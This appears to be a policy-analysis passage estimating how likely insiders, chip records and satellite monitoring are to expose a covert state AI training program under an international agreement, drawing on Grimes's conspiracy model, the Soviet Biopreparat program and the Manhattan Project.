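| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes's highest estimate is 60 times his lowest. In the simpler model, a team of 1,500 has a 2 per cent risk of exposure over three years at the lowest estimate and a 67 per cent risk at the highest. For a team of 150, the risks are 0.2 and 10 per cent. The assumed value of 0.0001 lies within Grimes's range, while 0.001 is about four times his highest estimate.

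Grimes's headcounts are the weakest part of the estimate. His figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, complained that this assumes even the janitors were involved. Grimes deliberately chose high counts to make p as low as he reasonably could. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the same method would give a p of about 0.0004, a hundred times higher. The estimate also depends on the start dates. Grimes counted the FBI case from 1992, when the bureau knew of the problem. If he had counted from 1932, when the laboratory opened, p would have been about a tenth as high.

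All three of Grimes's cases are conspiracies that were exposed, and nobody can count the ones that weren't. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, warns that the sample may therefore be biased. Grimes conceded that this might make p too high, but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. He may be right about PRISM, but nobody can check this without knowing how many secrets have held. Robbins also pointed out that the sample has no conspiracies of ten or 20 people, which would be the most useful cases for judging a small following team.

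Robbins also found a mathematical error. When the number of insiders changed over time, the original formula could make the total chance of exposure fall, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes fixed this in a *Correction* (2016) and used the repaired version in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The error didn't affect his main results, which assumed a constant number of insiders. Those results are also limited, however, because his formula caps expected exposures at one a year, so even an infinitely large conspiracy would take three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. This is why, in his model, a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 insiders lasts 3.7 years and a suppressed cancer cure with 714,000 lasts almost as long.

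Hagen, building on work by the philosopher M Dentith, raises an objection more useful to inspectors. None of the people who exposed the three scandals had taken part in the wrongdoing. Edward Snowden was a contractor who discovered the extent of the surveillance, Peter Buxtun worked for the health service that ran the Tuskegee study, and Frederic Whitehurst found fraud by others in his own laboratory. Colleagues who accidentally discover a covert program may therefore be as important to its detection as its members. If 20 engineers are secretly training a model inside a ministry or a large company, the people who could expose them include anyone who might notice missing chips or an unexplained budget.

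### Two secret weapons programs

The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons program for years after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked on it under civilian cover, many of them part of an organisation called Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of more than 40,000 workers. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected to Britain and revealed that the program was ten times as large as American or British intelligence had thought.

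The convention came into force in March 1975, about 14.5 years before Pasechnik defected. The next table counts his defection as the program's first exposure and, for simplicity, uses a constant staff size.

| Who counts as an insider | People | Exposures expected at p = 0.0001 | p implied by one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 40,000 | 58 | 0.000002 |
| Scientists | 9,000 | 13 | 0.000008 |
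| Experts on deadly pathogens | 1,000–2,000 | 1.5–2.9 | 0.00003–0.00007 |

If all 40,000 workers were equally likely to expose the program, p must have been far below 0.0001. But if only the pathogen experts knew enough to expose it, the chance of 14 years of silence would be between 5 and 23 per cent even with p at 0.0001, so the silence isn't very surprising. Even managers at Biopreparat weren't cleared to know about high-level decisions, so the smaller counts are probably closer to the number of people who could have described the whole program. The Soviet Union also restricted travel and punished dissent severely, so its scientists may have been less likely to talk than scientists in a more open state.

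The case also shows that exposure can be partial. Western intelligence agencies suspected a program before 1989 but badly underestimated it. Ken Alibek (then Kanatjan Alibekov), Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. His memoir, *Biohazard*, says that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the work. He had an interest in stressing his own importance, but if he was right, even a defector as senior as Pasechnik had left large gaps. Exposure also did not end the program at once, and Russia continued it for a time after the Soviet Union broke up. Inspectors who learn that a state is training a forbidden model might similarly know little about its size and might not be able to stop it.

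The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, had many more people and leaked to its main rival much sooner. AI Frontiers puts its peak workforce at nearly 129,000. Soviet spies obtained details of the bomb before the first test in July 1945, although most of the world learned of the project only after Hiroshima. Their sources at Los Alamos included two young physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and a machinist, David Greenglass. Fuchs gave them the diagram of the plutonium bomb. Hall's role stayed secret until very late in the twentieth century, according to the Wikipedia article *Nuclear espionage*. A monitor who watched only the leading physicists would have missed Greenglass.

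American security officers kept unusually good records of smaller leaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the project's official history for more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the 1,500 seem to have been careless remarks. If the workforce had been at its peak size for the last two years of the war, the rate would be about six leaks a year for every 1,000 workers, or 60 times the lower value of p assumed above.

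Very few of these leaks exposed the project to anyone who could use the information. Counting only three of the spies, Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, among 129,000 people over two years gives a p of about 0.00001. It would take about 26 spies to reach 0.0001. All three worked at Los Alamos, and if it had about 5,000 people in those years, its rate was at least 0.0003. As with Biopreparat, the answer depends mostly on who counts as an insider. For both programs, 0.0001 seems a reasonable order of magnitude for people with important knowledge, but too high for the whole workforce. The example with 1,000 builders and operators therefore probably overstates how likely they would be to expose a program, unless inspectors make it easy for them to report what they see.

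### Why insiders differ, and why they may talk together

To expose the program, someone must have a relevant fact, recognise its importance, decide to pass it on and find somebody who believes them. The p in the model combines all these steps. An electrician, for example, may know that a building uses a great deal of power but not what its computers do, while a researcher may know what the AI system can do and be unaware that an agreement forbids it.

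Getting a report believed can be the hardest part. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored his warnings. Hagen gives several examples of apparent confessions to famous crimes that changed few minds, partly because false confessions are common. If inspectors could confirm only half of all true reports, the effective p would halve, and the risk for a team of 1,500 would fall from 36 to 20 per cent.

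People's motives for keeping a secret also vary. According to the Manhattan Project's official history, secrecy rested largely on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and less on fear of the law. Engineers who believe that a rival state is also cheating might keep a covert AI program secret for similar reasons. A small team is probably also easier to fill with committed people, so p may fall as N falls. But each member of a small team is likely to understand more of the project, and so would make a better witness.

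A purge, an accident or a change of government could also make many members of a covert program more willing to talk at the same time. After the Soviet Union broke up, for example, several former Biopreparat employees who had stayed in Russia described their work in print and in interviews.

These shared influences affect the calculation. Suppose a program's staff have a 90 per cent chance of being loyal, with a p of 0.00001, and a 10 per cent chance of being disaffected, with a p of 0.00091. The average p is still 0.0001.

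| Insiders over three years | Everyone at p = 0.0001 | Loyal or disaffected together |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| 1,500 | 36% | 14% |

A large program is now much safer from detection than in the simple model, because its staff will probably all be loyal, while the small one is almost as safe as before. Cutting the team to a tenth of its size therefore reduces the risk of detection by a factor of less than four, compared with about eight when everyone acts independently. Inspectors lose less when teams shrink, but only because large teams were less likely to leak to begin with.

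The model also does not account for when exposure happens. Hagen notes that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. A follower state that finishes its AI model in 18 months has achieved its aim even if an engineer reports the project a year later, because by then the state can use the AI model and copy it to other computers. Inspectors therefore need reports early in the work, when the fewest people know about it.

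### What people can still reveal about a small team

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. Three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but they say it is unclear how effective the three personnel layers are. Whistleblower programs depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The paper's case for the personnel layers also starts from the fact that AI development employs many people today, and a following program might need only a small fraction of them.

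A whistleblower program can compensate for a smaller team if it raises p, the chance that each member talks. A team of 150 with a p of 0.001 is as likely to be caught as one of 1,500 with a p of 0.0001, so asylum and large rewards would have to raise p tenfold to compensate for a team one-tenth the size. There seems to be no evidence on whether they could. A channel that also welcomed reports from electricians, suppliers and office colleagues would increase the number of possible informants.

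Some whistleblower protections would do little against an undeclared program. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends protecting employees so that they can credibly vouch for their employers' claims. This is a useful check on a company that declares its training runs, but a secret laboratory makes no claims for its staff to confirm or deny.

Interviews can catch a small team if even a few of its members are on the inspectors' list. As an invented example, suppose three of 150 members are on it, and each interview has a 30 per cent chance of revealing an inconsistency. Inspectors would then have a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one lead a year, though they would still miss many of the real leads among the false alarms described earlier. If nobody on the team is on the list, interviews can reveal the program only through someone who noticed it from outside.

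Intelligence agencies can collect careless remarks without waiting for anyone to come forward. On the Manhattan Project, such remarks were far more common than deliberate disclosures. Agencies would also pick up many innocent remarks. In 1943 American investigators worried about several clergymen whose sermons mentioned the energy in uranium 235, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Intelligence findings are also difficult to use in an agreement, since other states may be unable to check them. An agency may refuse to say how it learned something, and a suspected state can dismiss the accusation as propaganda.

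States could start using whistleblowing and interviews soon, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could still be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems. Their proposals also cover only programs that use thousands of chips for several months. Repeating R1's training in a year takes only about 320 H100s. Even with more chips for experiments, such a project might be too small for any of these technical checks to cover.

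### How many chips could be hidden

The AI Futures Project estimated that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before an agreement like the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*. That is about 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of the scenario's world total of about 200 million. The median estimate was 1.5 million when the plan came out.

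That median doesn't allow for the chance that inspectors later find the chips. The project's members think inspectors very probably would find a hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents, the amount in one branch of the scenario, even without better lie detectors or new ways to verify what chips are doing. But they are less sure of this, and they disagreed among themselves about covert projects while writing the plan.

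Existing records also leave many chips unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could trace most of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these.

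These estimates measure different things, and smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government or unknown to American intelligence. But the estimates do suggest that the number of chips is uncertain by hundreds of thousands. Even the low end of the AI Futures Project's range would be about 600 times the number of chips needed to repeat R1's training in a year. A state copying an older model would probably have enough chips, so it wouldn't need the extra expertise that a shortage requires.

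### Which data centres monitors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten also ask how well monitors could find data centres of different sizes. The table adds the number of operations each centre could perform in a year, including any used for experiments, if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Operations in a year | If nobody hides it | If somebody tries to hide it |
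|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | Detectable | Hard to hide, but monitors can't rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Mostly detectable | Monitors can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Not detectable from its appearance | Not detectable from its appearance |

Satellites are the main way to detect larger projects, since a data centre with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one open test, a program that classified buildings from images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000 figure rests on that single analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

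Monitors using electricity records will find more candidates than they can easily check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit all the large ones, but the longer list would need a much bigger inspectorate, and it includes only buildings already known to be data centres.

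Even the smallest data centre in the table could exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, so looking for buildings isn't enough to enforce that limit without other evidence. It could work much better against a program trying to match a recent closed model, because such a program would probably need far more computing power.

That advantage will shrink if training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cited a threefold yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, a capability that requires 10,000 H100s today would require about 1,100 in two years, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as the required computing power falls.

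They are more optimistic about tracking new chips. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record every new chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. If that worked, a violator would be limited to chips it had hidden before the agreement began, and those would gradually wear out.

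### Putting the two kinds of evidence together

Chip records and human sources tend to supply different facts. Records may show that 5,000 chips have disappeared after a sale, but not where they went. An electrician may know about an unexplained building without knowing what is inside. With both, inspectors know how many chips are missing and which building to ask to visit. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include protections for whistleblowers and four include interviews or other human intelligence, but only two, both of which Scher helped write, would track where researchers work.

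Suppose chip monitoring has a 60 per cent chance of finding the program in the earlier example, whatever its staff do. With 1,500 researchers and 1,000 builders and operators, the chance that inspectors learn of it from either source is

1 − (1 − 0.53) × (1 − 0.60) ≈ 81%

With only 150 researchers, the combined chance of detection is about 72 per cent. Cutting the research staff by nine-tenths nearly halves the chance of exposure through people, but reduces the combined chance by only about nine percentage points. The 60 per cent chance of detection through chip monitoring is an invented figure, but the pattern holds whenever such monitoring works well regardless of the research team's size.

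A program that needs only a small data centre is harder to detect through leaks or by satellite, because fewer people build and run it and there is less to see. If p, the chance that any one person exposes the project in a given year, is 0.0001, twenty researchers and ten operators working for two years would have a 0.6 per cent chance of exposure. At a p of 0.001, the chance would be about 6 per cent. With the necessary experience, they could train a model like R1 in that time. If nobody on the team talked, inspectors would have to rely mainly on finding a few hundred chips missing from sales records, and those records would have to go back to before the agreement began.
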